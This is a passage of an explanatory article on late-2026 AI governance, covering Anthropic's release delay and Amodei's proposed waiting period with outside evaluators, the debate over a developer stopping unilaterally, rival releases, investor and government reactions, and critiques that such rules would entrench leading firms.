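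Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days alone, although Amodei thinks them desirable. A worried player in an assurance game does the same when it cannot trust its rival. Häggström rejects that reasoning, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander publicly argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised his argument.

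A developer that stopped alone would gain little time if its rivals were only a few months behind, so most of the benefit would have to come from the warning it sent by stopping. A company that gave up tens of billions of dollars in revenue would be hard to dismiss as seeking publicity, and governments might take its warning more seriously than an essay. They might also ignore it, and the world would then have lost one of its more cautious developers. None of the leading companies has tried this, so there is little evidence either way.

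### Rivals, investors and governments

Google did not slow its releases. An article on Freedom Bunker, which republishes other sites' articles, lists four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of programming agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". None of this conflicted with Hassabis's support for outside evaluators, because he had not promised fewer releases.

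Anthropic and OpenAI both had strong reasons to keep showing investors growth. Anthropic warned shareholders in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose by about 10%, to $101.10, on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the six-week delay, but they evidently did not regard it as a disaster. In September, while OpenAI's leaders were agreeing that AI should slow down, the company was considering a funding round that would value it at $1.5 trillion.

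President Trump rejected any slowdown. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that slowing down would benefit only China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly. Cyprus Mail describes Chinese proposals for security assessments, outside testing and state-backed standards, while Congress had made little progress on any bill to regulate AI. The Chinese proposals concern safety and would not necessarily slow the country's companies, but they make it harder to argue that only American developers would accept restrictions.

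The American government reached two agreements that might help later. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development, though Altman later argued that a discussion of perplexity could further its goals.

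A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. Amodei welcomed the channel. It is far from an agreement to slow down, but two governments would need a way to discuss accidents before they could verify a pause. Neither agreement would have stopped Google from releasing its four models or a Chinese company from training a better one.

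### Rules that could protect the leaders

Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that it discussed controlling AI at length but didn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out, since only they can afford the lawyers.

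The blogger at Tech Trenches makes the same point with figures. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market and could easily pay for government tests, resident evaluators and a wait of up to 90 days. A new company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. The wait would also favor whoever is ahead, because the leader could sell its new model to customers during those 90 days, while a challenger that needed its own new model for research would fall further behind.

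In its favour, the proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would not affect most small companies. Frontier companies have already spent enormous sums on computing, and an evaluator's salary would add little to their costs. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that obey the federal rules to remain liable for negligence, whereas a company that cared only about protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite.

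Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked for something closer to the opposite. According to Tech Trenches, the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After Politico reported on the draft in October, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's essay is the more recent statement, but in it he names no bill or congressional sponsor for the waiting period.
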